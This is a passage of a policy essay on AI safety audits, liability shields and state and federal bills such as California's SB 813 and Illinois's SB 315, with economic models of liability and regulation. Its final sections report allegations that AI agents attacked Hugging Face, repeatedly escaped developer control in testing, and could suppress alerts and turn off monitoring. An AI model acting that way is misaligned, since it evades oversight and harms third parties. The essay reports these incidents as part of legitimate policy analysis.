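The review would still be a claims audit, however, so it would check whether the developer is honest rather than whether its systems are safe. Suppose the developer reports that its ransomware safeguards are poor and the risk to hospitals is high. If the evaluator agrees, the developer passes. Publicity might shame the company into doing better, but no one can force it to improve without some rule about acceptable risk.

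### Floors, ladders and old tests

A public standard sets the same test for every developer, so customers and insurers can compare the results. A developer can't pass simply by promising little, and it gets no credit for bigger promises until it keeps them. Brundage and colleagues worry that without such comparisons, a careless company can make the same reassuring claims as a careful one while spending much less on safety.

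Some developers now want binding standards as well. In 2024 Anthropic supported outside testing but said it was not obvious which standards would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to airplanes. He wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The experts who advised Newsom in November also want the state to set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But CalMatters notes that the state would refer to national and international standards in setting its own.

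The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards. An auditor applying a *minimum compliance standard* would examine whether a system works effectively and whether its developer's internal controls meet the requirements of state law. An *advanced safety standard* was for identifying systems that substantially exceed those requirements, reflect emerging best practices and achieve "demonstrable outcomes". Only IVOs, the auditors with proven expertise, were meant to apply the advanced tier. The scheme was voluntary, and nobody would have been liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

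For frontier developers, the minimum tier may add little to a claims audit. Under this tier, auditors check compliance with state law, and the main state law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, requires developers to write a framework and follow it. An auditor applying the tier to the ransomware safeguard could therefore be checking only whether the developer had kept its own promise, unless the legislature adds its own requirements.

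The advanced tier would go much further. The commission's criteria had to cover foreseeable misuse, the adequacy of the measures against it, and whether the level of risk was appropriate given who might be hurt and how badly. An IVO could hardly apply these criteria to the ransomware safeguard without considering hospitals. But a developer with weak safeguards could stop at the minimum tier or skip both, so the companies that took the tougher test would mostly be those that expected to pass.

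The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, favored a standing body because technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect. A commission can revise its standards without waiting for the legislature. The June text required it to do so at least once a year, but the committee's amendments changed this to "regularly", to spare the commission from constant review as its standards accumulated. The change is understandable for a small body, but a standard for AI agents could become badly outdated in much less than a year.

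Business groups doubted that the commission could do the job. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The complaint about expertise is fair, although the bill did provide for working groups. The Chamber's alternative would be too slow, because a standard that takes many years to negotiate would describe models no longer in use. TechNet, a trade association, objected that California's "best practices" might conflict with those that states such as Ohio and Connecticut were developing. The amendments partly addressed this by telling the commission to align with existing frameworks and accept audits prepared for similar rules where it could.

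Good standards can also stop working once companies know what they are. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that people judged on a measure work to improve the measure instead of what it stands for. A developer facing the 2,000 ransomware requests might train its model to recognize those requests, which would raise its score without making the hospital any safer. Auditors can keep the questions secret and change them often, but each change makes results harder to compare from year to year.

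### Can the government name only the outcome?

An outcome audit avoids some of these problems, because a goal such as protecting hospitals from ransomware lasts longer than any test of it. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, supported SB 813 on this basis, describing a system in which the state sets outcomes in the public interest and qualified experts verify whether AI systems achieve them. Brundage and colleagues also favor keeping goals stable while practices change. They note that governments could set a maximum level of risk in certain areas, but don't recommend a specific path.

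But much of the standard then exists only in the auditor's judgment. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have required large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) twice a year. The IVO would verify compliance and also assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. If the government has not said how much risk is acceptable, one IVO might find a developer's ransomware safeguards adequate and another might not, without either making a factual mistake. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If they rarely did, passing an audit would depend mostly on which auditor the developer had chosen.

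Auditors could check some risks against a public standard and others against the developer's own claims. Information security has an established profession of testers who break into companies' systems with permission, so audits against a public standard for protecting models from theft could probably start soon. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would escape human control. Until someone does, requiring developers to make definite claims about that risk, and checking those claims, is likely to be more useful than certifying developers against an immature standard.

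### When a pass blocks a lawsuit

If an audit has no legal effect, a weak one can mislead people, but the hospital patient can still sue and argue that the developer should have done more. If passing the audit blocks her claim, the audit's requirements determine what care the developer owed her.

If the legislature protected developers from liability when they passed an audit of their own claims, developers would in effect write the terms of their own protection. A developer could promise to block ransomware requests made in English through its public chatbot, keep that promise and pass. If an attacker wrote in another language or used the business version, a patient harmed by the attack would lose her legal claim, even though nobody had judged the safeguards reasonable.

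A liability shield tied to a rules audit would at least reflect a public decision, but it would treat a minimum standard as all the care the law requires. A developer that met the 99% refusal rate would gain no further protection by guarding against long, manipulative conversations. Since *The T.J. Hooper*, courts have refused to treat compliance with industry custom as conclusive proof of reasonable care, and they seldom treat compliance with safety regulations that way. An outcome audit comes closest to the question a jury would ask, but the auditor would answer it in advance, probably while working for the developer, and without hearing from the patient.

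An auditor working at assurance level AAL-1 can't detect deliberate concealment, so a developer that hid its worst test results could still obtain protection from liability. A statute could withdraw that protection from developers that deceive their auditors, as Ball proposed, but the patient would first have to discover the deception.

The July amendments to SB 813 were more cautious. If someone sued over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under one of the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts already treat compliance with regulations in much the same way. The clause covered both tiers and applied whether or not the system passed, so it could help either side. The developer could cite an advanced audit as evidence of care, and the plaintiff could point out that the developer had settled for the minimum or had failed.

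Brundage and colleagues, who include both supporters and critics of liability shields, take no position on whether to have them. They warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best practices could not plausibly have prevented. A claims audit can't show whether the best practices were followed, because it checks the developer only against its own promises. Someone would first have to define the best practices for preventing a misuse such as ransomware, and then check that the developer had followed them.

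## Do developers need a legal concession before they accept audits?

Under Ball's 2025 scheme, developers accept audits and the law protects them from some lawsuits in return. If developers would accept audits anyway, the public gives up those lawsuits for nothing. Legislators in several states and in Congress have proposed audits with a generous concession, with a small one and with none. Their bills provide some evidence on whether an audit law can pass without a concession, but weaker evidence on whether a developer would volunteer for an audit without one.

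### SB 813 starts with a shield

In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of an unrelated California bill with a plan for certifying AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) required the attorney general to designate one or more private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" as certifiers. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could defeat the claim by proving that the AI model or application had a certificate at the time. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

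SB 813's shield was much wider than Ball's. His would have covered only claims over what a developer's users did, and would not have applied if the developer had been reckless or grossly negligent. Under SB 813, the hospital patient would have lost even if she proved the developer was reckless, and even if the model had escaped and attacked the hospital without any customer's help. Pillsbury, a law firm, called the provision a "certification shield" and told clients that a certificate could become a strategic asset.

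In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 29, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to most of the plan. They wrote that the bill gave "near total immunity" to everyone who used a certified system and to its developer. In one of their examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff added that companies would have a reason not to investigate the systems they used, because what they learned might later help prove intent.

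In the analysis, the staff also questioned whether developers needed the liability protection at all. They suggested that a certificate could be enough of an incentive by itself if it earned the trust of customers and of officials who buy software for the government.

Consumer and children's groups opposed the shield. They pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even while the attorney general was acting against the certifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, said the law did not need to change because a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards.

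If McNerney meant the shield to win the industry's consent, it failed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, all opposed SB 813 while it still offered the shield. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". TechNet preferred established standards bodies, and both groups disliked the exclusion of industry from the certifying organizations. The committee listed only 21 individuals and Fathom as supporters, and Fathom had sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier. Some developers may have liked the shield privately, but no AI company supported it on the record.

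### How the shield disappeared

The legislature weakened the protection in 2025, removed it in January 2026 and added a much smaller provision that July.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the private auditors | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** | Attorney general | Defeats injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| **May 2025** | Attorney general | Creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
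| **January 2026** | A new state AI commission | No special effect |
| **July 2026** | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Relevant but not conclusive |
| **September 2026 (law)** | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

The liability shield lost most of its strength at the Judiciary Committee hearing. To address the staff's concerns, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a presumption of care that protected only developers. A plaintiff could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". A presumption this easy to overcome would have done very little to hinder the hospital patient's claim. The committee then approved the bill 10–0.

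The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that, even in the weaker version, the presumption could make trials more complex and the attorney general might need significant money to designate certifiers. The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025), and it made no further progress that year.

On January 5, 2026, McNerney dropped the presumption and gave a new commission the job of choosing certifiers, now called IVOs. The Senate's floor analysis of this version gives no reason for dropping the presumption. Cost may have been one reason, since the new text removed both expenses the appropriations staff had described, although a commission would also need money. Politics may have been another. The Consumer Attorneys and the children's groups still opposed the bill in January, but by July the California Assembly Committee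 on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer listed them as opponents.

TechNet complained that the January version "lacks clear incentives". This is the best evidence in the bill's history that developers wanted something in return for certification. But TechNet had also opposed the bill when it contained a very large incentive. Fathom continued to sponsor SB 813 without the shield, so at least one of the shield's original backers thought the scheme was worth having on its own.

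The bill then lost most of its requirements too. In the July version, the commission would have written two tiers of safety standards. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and the standards and added a statement that no company has to hire an IVO. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed these changes in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. On August 30 the Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against the final text.

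SB 813 therefore became law without a liability shield. But it doesn't require developers to accept a demanding audit, so it doesn't show that they would accept one without getting something in return.

### What section 8898.4 adds

The signed text of SB 813 mostly regulates auditors. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Under Section 8898.4, the law does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to undergo an audit, and does not make anyone liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system against a standard "identified" under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

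For a negligence claim, this is almost exactly the common-law rule on compliance with custom and regulation. The Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that courts could already do something close to this.

The provision may make a small difference in two ways. First, the developer in the hospital case would no longer have to persuade the judge that an audit is relevant. The judge could still exclude the report for other reasons, for example as hearsay, because the auditor wrote it outside court. Second, the provision applies to every kind of lawsuit over harm from AI, including strict product liability. California courts traditionally excluded evidence of industry custom from strict product liability cases, until the state's supreme court allowed it for some purposes in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018). SB 813 could make it easier for a developer to show the jury an audit in those cases.

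It's unclear which audits qualify. After the August amendments, the state no longer writes its own standards. The agency must "identify and consider" existing ones when it sets the criteria for IVOs, and working groups will advise on the "identification of standards". The Business Software Alliance objects that the law does not specify who formally identifies a standard, or how a court should decide whether it applies to a given system. A developer that pays for an audit in 2027 can't be sure the provision will ever cover that audit.

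The association also thinks the provision could make audits less voluntary than the law says they are, because companies that know juries will hear about audits may buy them to protect themselves in court. The association asked the legislature to add that the lack of an audit cannot establish negligence by itself, but the final law doesn't say this. The hospital patient could therefore still cite a refusal to be audited as evidence of carelessness, as *The T.J. Hooper* suggests.

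If the Business Software Alliance's objection is right, a rule can push developers into getting audited even if it gives them no protection. That would count against the view that developers need a concession.

The incentive is probably weak for now, though. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and lowers a developer's chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by one percentage point. It would save $500,000 on average, so the developer wouldn't buy it for that reason alone. If it lowered the chance by three points, it would save $1.5 million and be worth buying. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic, because no court has applied the provision. The audit may also find something the patient's lawyers can use against the developer.

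Developers have other reasons to opt in. A certificate from a state-designated auditor may reassure customers or an insurer. The law also requires the agency to avoid duplication where practicable, for instance by accepting audits done under similar rules. A company that must buy an Illinois audit starting in 2028 might be able to use it in a California court if the auditor followed a standard California had identified. But in that case the company would have bought the audit because of Illinois's mandate rather than California's offer.

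### Bills that offered nothing in return

Several states considered mandating audits without offering developers legal protection, and the first attempts failed. California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and the legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In the part of his veto message that Judiciary Committee staff quote, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than the risks they posed. The veto is therefore weak evidence that audits need a legal concession, since most legislators had voted for them without one.

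The next year, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits of large developers starting in 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement before it became law. The Assembly committee found the same pattern in California bills on health-care AI and on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. When the committee reported in July 2026, California had not enacted any bill with an AI audit requirement.

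The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of rules on who may do an audit and what standards they must apply, though the case looks like support for the idea that audits cannot pass without a concession. It quoted a letter in which four business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called today's AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Ball gave a reason similar to the committee's for thinking California and New York were right to drop their requirements.

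The explanation is reasonable, but it was also convenient for companies that did not want audits. The business groups wrote their letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill to register auditors and hold them to rules. The Business Software Alliance later argued that it was premature to designate auditors before the legislature had decided which uses of AI needed auditing. If lawmakers had accepted both arguments, they could not have required audits or recognized auditors, because each step would have had to wait for the other.

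However, neither argument is a request for protection from lawsuits. The business groups wanted narrower duties, clearer rules and established standards bodies. California eventually gave them some of this by removing requirements from SB 813.

### Why Illinois's bill passed

In May 2026, Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits, by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, even though it leaves people's right to sue intact. Their support suggests that frontier developers don't need protection from lawsuits before they accept audits.

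OpenAI's position had changed considerably in eight months. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). By then, the bill no longer required audits. OpenAI had argued that national rules were better than a patchwork of state ones. After the signing, its spokesperson said that, if implemented correctly, the law would be "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

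The most dramatic incidents of 2026 can't explain this change, because OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until July. Attitudes were already shifting by June, when Amodei wrote that dangers he had once treated as abstract were "clearly here" and called for binding rules. Anthropic had expected since 2024 that the law would eventually require some form of outside testing.

SB 315 also requires fairly little of the companies that supported it. They write most of the criteria for their own audits, choose their own auditors and have until 2028 to hire them. Their support shows that large developers will accept a modest audit without protection from liability, but not that they would accept the kind of auditor California's November report proposes, who applies demanding public standards and can report everything to the state.

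SB 315 would let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, which they may see as a concession. OpenAI's comment on SB 53 suggests that the company judges state laws partly by whether they lead to a single national rulebook. A law that closely follows those of California and New York, and lets companies switch to a federal one, fits that aim. This option would be much better for the hospital patient than a liability shield, because she would keep her claim.

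### In Congress the concession is pre-emption

Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption. This could give a frontier developer one set of rules instead of several and stop states from adding stricter ones. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws without regulating developers in exchange. The Senate rejected the attempt that July, voting 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

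The main proposals in the House since then have combined pre-emption with audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the act could pre-empt three state laws on frontier developers.

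In exchange, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would face the draft's twice-yearly IVO audits. These are stricter than Illinois's because they also assess whether a safety framework is adequate. The companies would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records. According to the Assembly committee, a federal center would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general.

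If Congress had passed this draft in early 2027 and it had displaced Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois audits due to begin in 2028 could not have started until 2030. More frequent and more thorough federal audits would have replaced them, so the public might well have gained. The greater loss would have been to a state such as California that wanted to go further than Congress.

Whether people could still sue during the three years would depend on the law's wording, and the Supreme Court has read similar laws differently. Federal law bars states from adding their own "requirements" for certain medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court held that this blocks many injury suits, because a jury verdict also imposes a requirement. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a federal ban on state boating laws and regulations did not block injury suits. That statute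 also said that compliance did not relieve anyone of common-law liability. If Congress wants the hospital patient to keep her claim, it would be safest to say so in the law.

The draft drew opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Early in the history of SB 813, a large concession also failed to win over business groups.

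In July the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill has two levels of audit. Large frontier developers would need an annual independent claims audit, much like Illinois's, of whether they followed their own frameworks. Licensed IVOs would also continually assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks do enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

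The pre-emption is narrower too. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes it as covering the same subjects that the bill regulates. PRIA's *HR9925*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, lists these as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, all related to catastrophic risk. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. If "new" means imposed after the Act, Illinois could keep its audits, but California could not adopt the November report's plan for IVOs inside frontier companies. If it means anything beyond what the Act requires, existing state laws could also be at risk.

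Under PRIA, states could still enforce general laws such as negligence, so the hospital patient's claim would probably survive. The attack on her hospital may also be too small to count as a catastrophic risk. A developer facing a larger claim might argue, as in the medical device cases, that a verdict against it would be a new obligation. The court's decision would depend on the Act's exact definitions.

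Even without protection from lawsuits, developers might accept regular audits in exchange for the more predictable treatment that the FRONTIER Act offers. The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for companies that disobeyed. But no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off public access to Anthropic's newest model without written rules of this kind.

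Anthropic's June proposal for federal law would make outside reviews of developers' risk reports compulsory within six months of enactment. Evaluators could publish their criticisms as long as they protected confidential information. In the passages on evaluation that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic does not ask for protection from lawsuits in return. It suggests that the government pay for evaluations or arrange a common fund, so that evaluators do not depend financially on the companies they examine.

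None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in September. Congress had passed no audit bill by late November. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who led the 2025 push for the moratorium, is working on a separate draft with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. So the final terms of any bargain could be quite different.

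Pre-emption may also be a concession to lawmakers rather than to companies, and the sponsors might need it even if every frontier developer accepted audits without it. The Trump administration and leading Republicans have wanted a pause on state AI laws since at least 2025. The White House has also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Some of these Republicans might support audits only as part of a law that restrains the states. Trahan had to defend the pre-emption provision to its critics, and Scott Peters, another Democratic sponsor, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork.

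### How much the companies' support shows

Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in August 2026. OpenAI endorsed them on September 9, a few hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. By then both bills had passed, and neither required any developer to hire an auditor, so OpenAI gave up almost nothing by endorsing them. The Business Software Alliance, which lists OpenAI as a member, had opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier, so a trade association's letter does not reliably show what each of its members will accept.

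Politicians were under new pressure too. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Newsom referred to "recent incidents" when he was asked about those concerns. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney connected the law to what people had learned "just this week" about the danger. A developer that opposed even a voluntary scheme then would have risked its reputation and perhaps a harsher law.

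Like a legal reward, pressure of this kind raises b, an audit's benefit to the developer. Public alarm does so by making refusal worse for the developer, and the hospital patient gives up nothing. But alarm can fade, and a company that announced its support can then withdraw it. Illinois's audit duty will still apply in 2028 whether or not OpenAI and Anthropic continue to favor it.

The case for a concession is therefore stronger for voluntary schemes than for mandates. A developer that can refuse an audit may need a reason to accept it once public attention fades, and SB 813 gives it only a weak one. Legislators who require audits do not have to persuade each company. They need enough votes, and in Illinois they got them without taking away anyone's right to sue.

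## What protection from liability is worth, and who bears its cost

A developer that can refuse an audit will compare what a certification scheme saves it with what the scheme costs. Let E be the damages it expects to avoid each year by joining, V the extra business a certificate brings, A the price of the audit, and S the cost of the safeguards the certifier requires. The developer joins if

E + V > A + S

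S counts only safeguards that the developer would not have bought anyway. A legislature can raise E by broadening the legal protection, but E also depends on how often injured people win in court, because protection from lawsuits that rarely succeed is worth little.

### An invented example

Suppose that customers' misuse of a model, such as an attack on a chain of hospitals, has a 2% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $40 million a year. Victims recover their losses half the time. An audit costs $3 million a year, and the required safeguards cost $12 million a year and halve the risk. For now, assume that a certificate brings in no extra business.

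With liability alone, the developer expects to pay $20 million a year in damages. The safeguards would reduce that to $10 million but cost $12 million, for a total of $22 million, so the developer skips them. Society is worse off, because the safeguards would prevent $20 million of expected harm, which is more than they cost.

If the law gives certified developers full protection from liability, joining the scheme costs a developer $15 million and removes $20 million of expected damages, so the developer joins. The table compares this with other arrangements. All figures are expected yearly amounts, and the victims' loss is their uncompensated harm.

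| Arrangement | Safeguards? | Developer pays | Victims' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability alone** | No | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| **Full shield for certified developers** | Yes | $15 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| **Mandatory audit and safeguards, liability intact** | Yes | $25 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| **Liability alone, victims always recover** | Yes | $32 million | $0 | $32 million |
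| **Shield on offer, victims recover a quarter of the time** | No, the developer stays out | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

The shield leaves the victims' expected loss at $20 million, because an attack is half as likely but they collect nothing if it happens. The developer keeps the whole $5 million gain. The hospital patient might still prefer the shield, since money can't fully make up for a lasting injury and she is less likely to suffer one. But the mandate prevents just as much harm at the same total cost, and it makes the developer bear $10 million a year that the victims would bear under the shield.

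With these costs, the shield improves safety only if victims recover between 37.5% and 60% of the time. Below that range, the developer would not join, and above it, the developer would buy the safeguards without any scheme but would still join for the legal protection. Victims would then give up their claims in return for little more than an annual audit. Too few AI verdicts exist to estimate the real recovery rate.

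Extra business from certification could make protection from liability unnecessary. At the original recovery rate of one half, the developer would want a certificate that brought in more than $5 million a year, even if its liability stayed the same. Legislators therefore have a reason to find out how much customers value a certificate before they add legal protection to it.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about average costs, but most companies also dislike unpredictable ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get any. A developer that feared the same problem would pay more than $20 million to avoid liability expected to cost $20 million.

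The example also assumes that victims win equally often whatever the developer does. Under negligence law, good safeguards should help the developer defend itself. If they lowered the victims' success rate from a half to a quarter, the developer would pay $12 million for safeguards and $5 million in expected damages. The $17 million total is less than the $20 million it would pay without safeguards, so it would buy them even without a shield. Ordinary negligence law may therefore work better than it does in the first row of the table, if courts can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

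### Precautions the certifier does not require

Suppose a developer with all the required safeguards finds one more measure, which the certifier's rules don't mention. It would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.8%, preventing $4 million of expected harm a year.

A developer that is still liable and loses half its cases would save $2 million in expected damages by buying the measure, so it buys it. Under the mandate in the table, its yearly cost falls from $25 million to $24 million, and the victims' loss falls from $10 million to $8 million. A shielded developer would save nothing by buying the measure, so it doesn't, and the victims still bear $20 million a year instead of $16 million.

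The certifier could add the measure to its rules, but only if it knows about it. The developer's engineers are most likely to find such a measure, and a shielded developer that tells its certifier may only increase its own costs. Ball's exception for gross negligence probably wouldn't help either, since leaving out a precaution that no rule requires looks like ordinary carelessness. The company might still spend the money to protect its reputation. But new models keep creating dangers that last year's rules did not cover, so the rules are likely to omit many useful precautions at any given time.

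### Shavell's case for using rules and liability together

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied when society should rely on lawsuits and when it should rely on safety rules. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), he says the choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) states the argument mathematically and concludes that society generally does best by using both.

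An earlier version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the full reasoning. A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x)h

But the firm has limited assets, y, and its victims sue only with probability q. It therefore minimizes

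x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. A firm with $1 billion and a 50% chance of being sued treats a $10 billion accident as if it were a $500 million one. It spends too little on care, and once the harm exceeds its assets, a still larger harm does not make it any more careful.

A safety rule avoids this problem because the firm has to comply before anything goes wrong. In the model, however, the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. The safest firms then spend too much on safety and the most dangerous ones too little.

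If firms must meet the standard and also remain liable, the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then relax the standard, which spares the safest firms some needless expense. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms are also liable, with assets of $80,000 each and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the best standard falls to $70, and all but the safest few choose to spend more. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, the best standard is $86.12 again, because liability is too weak to make any firm exceed it.

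Shavell observes that the law broadly follows this pattern, since many risky activities are subject to both rules and lawsuits.

A full shield removes liability and leaves only the standard. In the model, a certified firm would then spend exactly what the standard required, so the standard would have to be as strict as if lawsuits did not exist, at $86.12 instead of $70. For an AI developer, a stricter standard means a higher S, which makes joining less attractive. A legislature that offers a broad shield therefore needs demanding certifiers, which will attract fewer developers.

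Some of Shavell's assumptions fit AI badly. He assumes that firms know how much harm they could do, but frontier developers are often surprised by their own models. In an extension, he shows that if firms underestimate a danger the regulator understands, the regulator should set a stricter standard. His main model also leaves out administrative costs, which he thinks favor liability because court costs arise only after someone is hurt. Every audited developer, by contrast, pays for an audit each year, even if its models never harm anyone.

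### Catastrophes and the judgment-proof developer

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages that a court might award. In the earlier example, a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If courts could collect at most $100 billion from the developer, it would expect to pay no more than $1 million a year, and only $500,000 if victims won half the time. Protection from those claims would be worth less to the developer than even the $3 million audit costs.

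The real figure could be lower still. Much of a frontier developer's value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and a catastrophe might wipe out that value before any court ordered the developer to pay.

A liability shield is therefore worth least to a developer for the dangers that most worry supporters of mandatory audits. It also removes little deterrence there, because fear of lawsuits did little to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster in the first place. If an audit scheme reduces that risk, the auditors' requirements will be the reason, and a developer has little financial reason to accept strict requirements voluntarily. Shavell's analysis points toward a mandate for harms of this size. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to make developers pay for the same danger in advance.

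Some events that the law calls catastrophic are smaller than this. According to CalMatters, California's threshold for damage is $1 billion, similar to Illinois's. The largest developers could pay that much, so liability still gives them a reason to prevent such an event, but a start-up with an equally dangerous model might not be able to pay a tenth of it.

Protection from liability is worth more to the developer, and costs victims more, when harms are smaller and more frequent. If auditors concentrate on catastrophes, the hospital patient could lose her claim because the developer had an audit, even though the audit didn't cover attacks like the one that injured her.

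### Harms that never reach court

Shavell argues that victims might not sue if they can't trace the harm to its source, if it appears only after many years, or if it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. For example, a patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or neither.

A hospital that finds ransomware on its computers will often not know which model, if any, helped to write it. A fraud that takes $40 from each of a million people does $40 million of harm, but hardly any victims would hire a lawyer to recover $40. A class action, which combines many small claims, could help if the victims could identify the developer.

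Sometimes even the developer does not know what its models have done. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

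IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 incidents are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody, but anyone harmed in an undisclosed incident may not know whom to sue, and the evidence may be missing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit notes that in October OpenAI reported agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

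Audits can make lawsuits over such incidents more effective. If an auditor records the incidents, victims are more likely to be able to trace the harm, provided that they or a public official can see the findings. In Shavell's terms, the audit raises q. A liability shield would remove that benefit for any claim it blocked.

### How much is at stake now?

California filed its suit on November 16, 2026, under its unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

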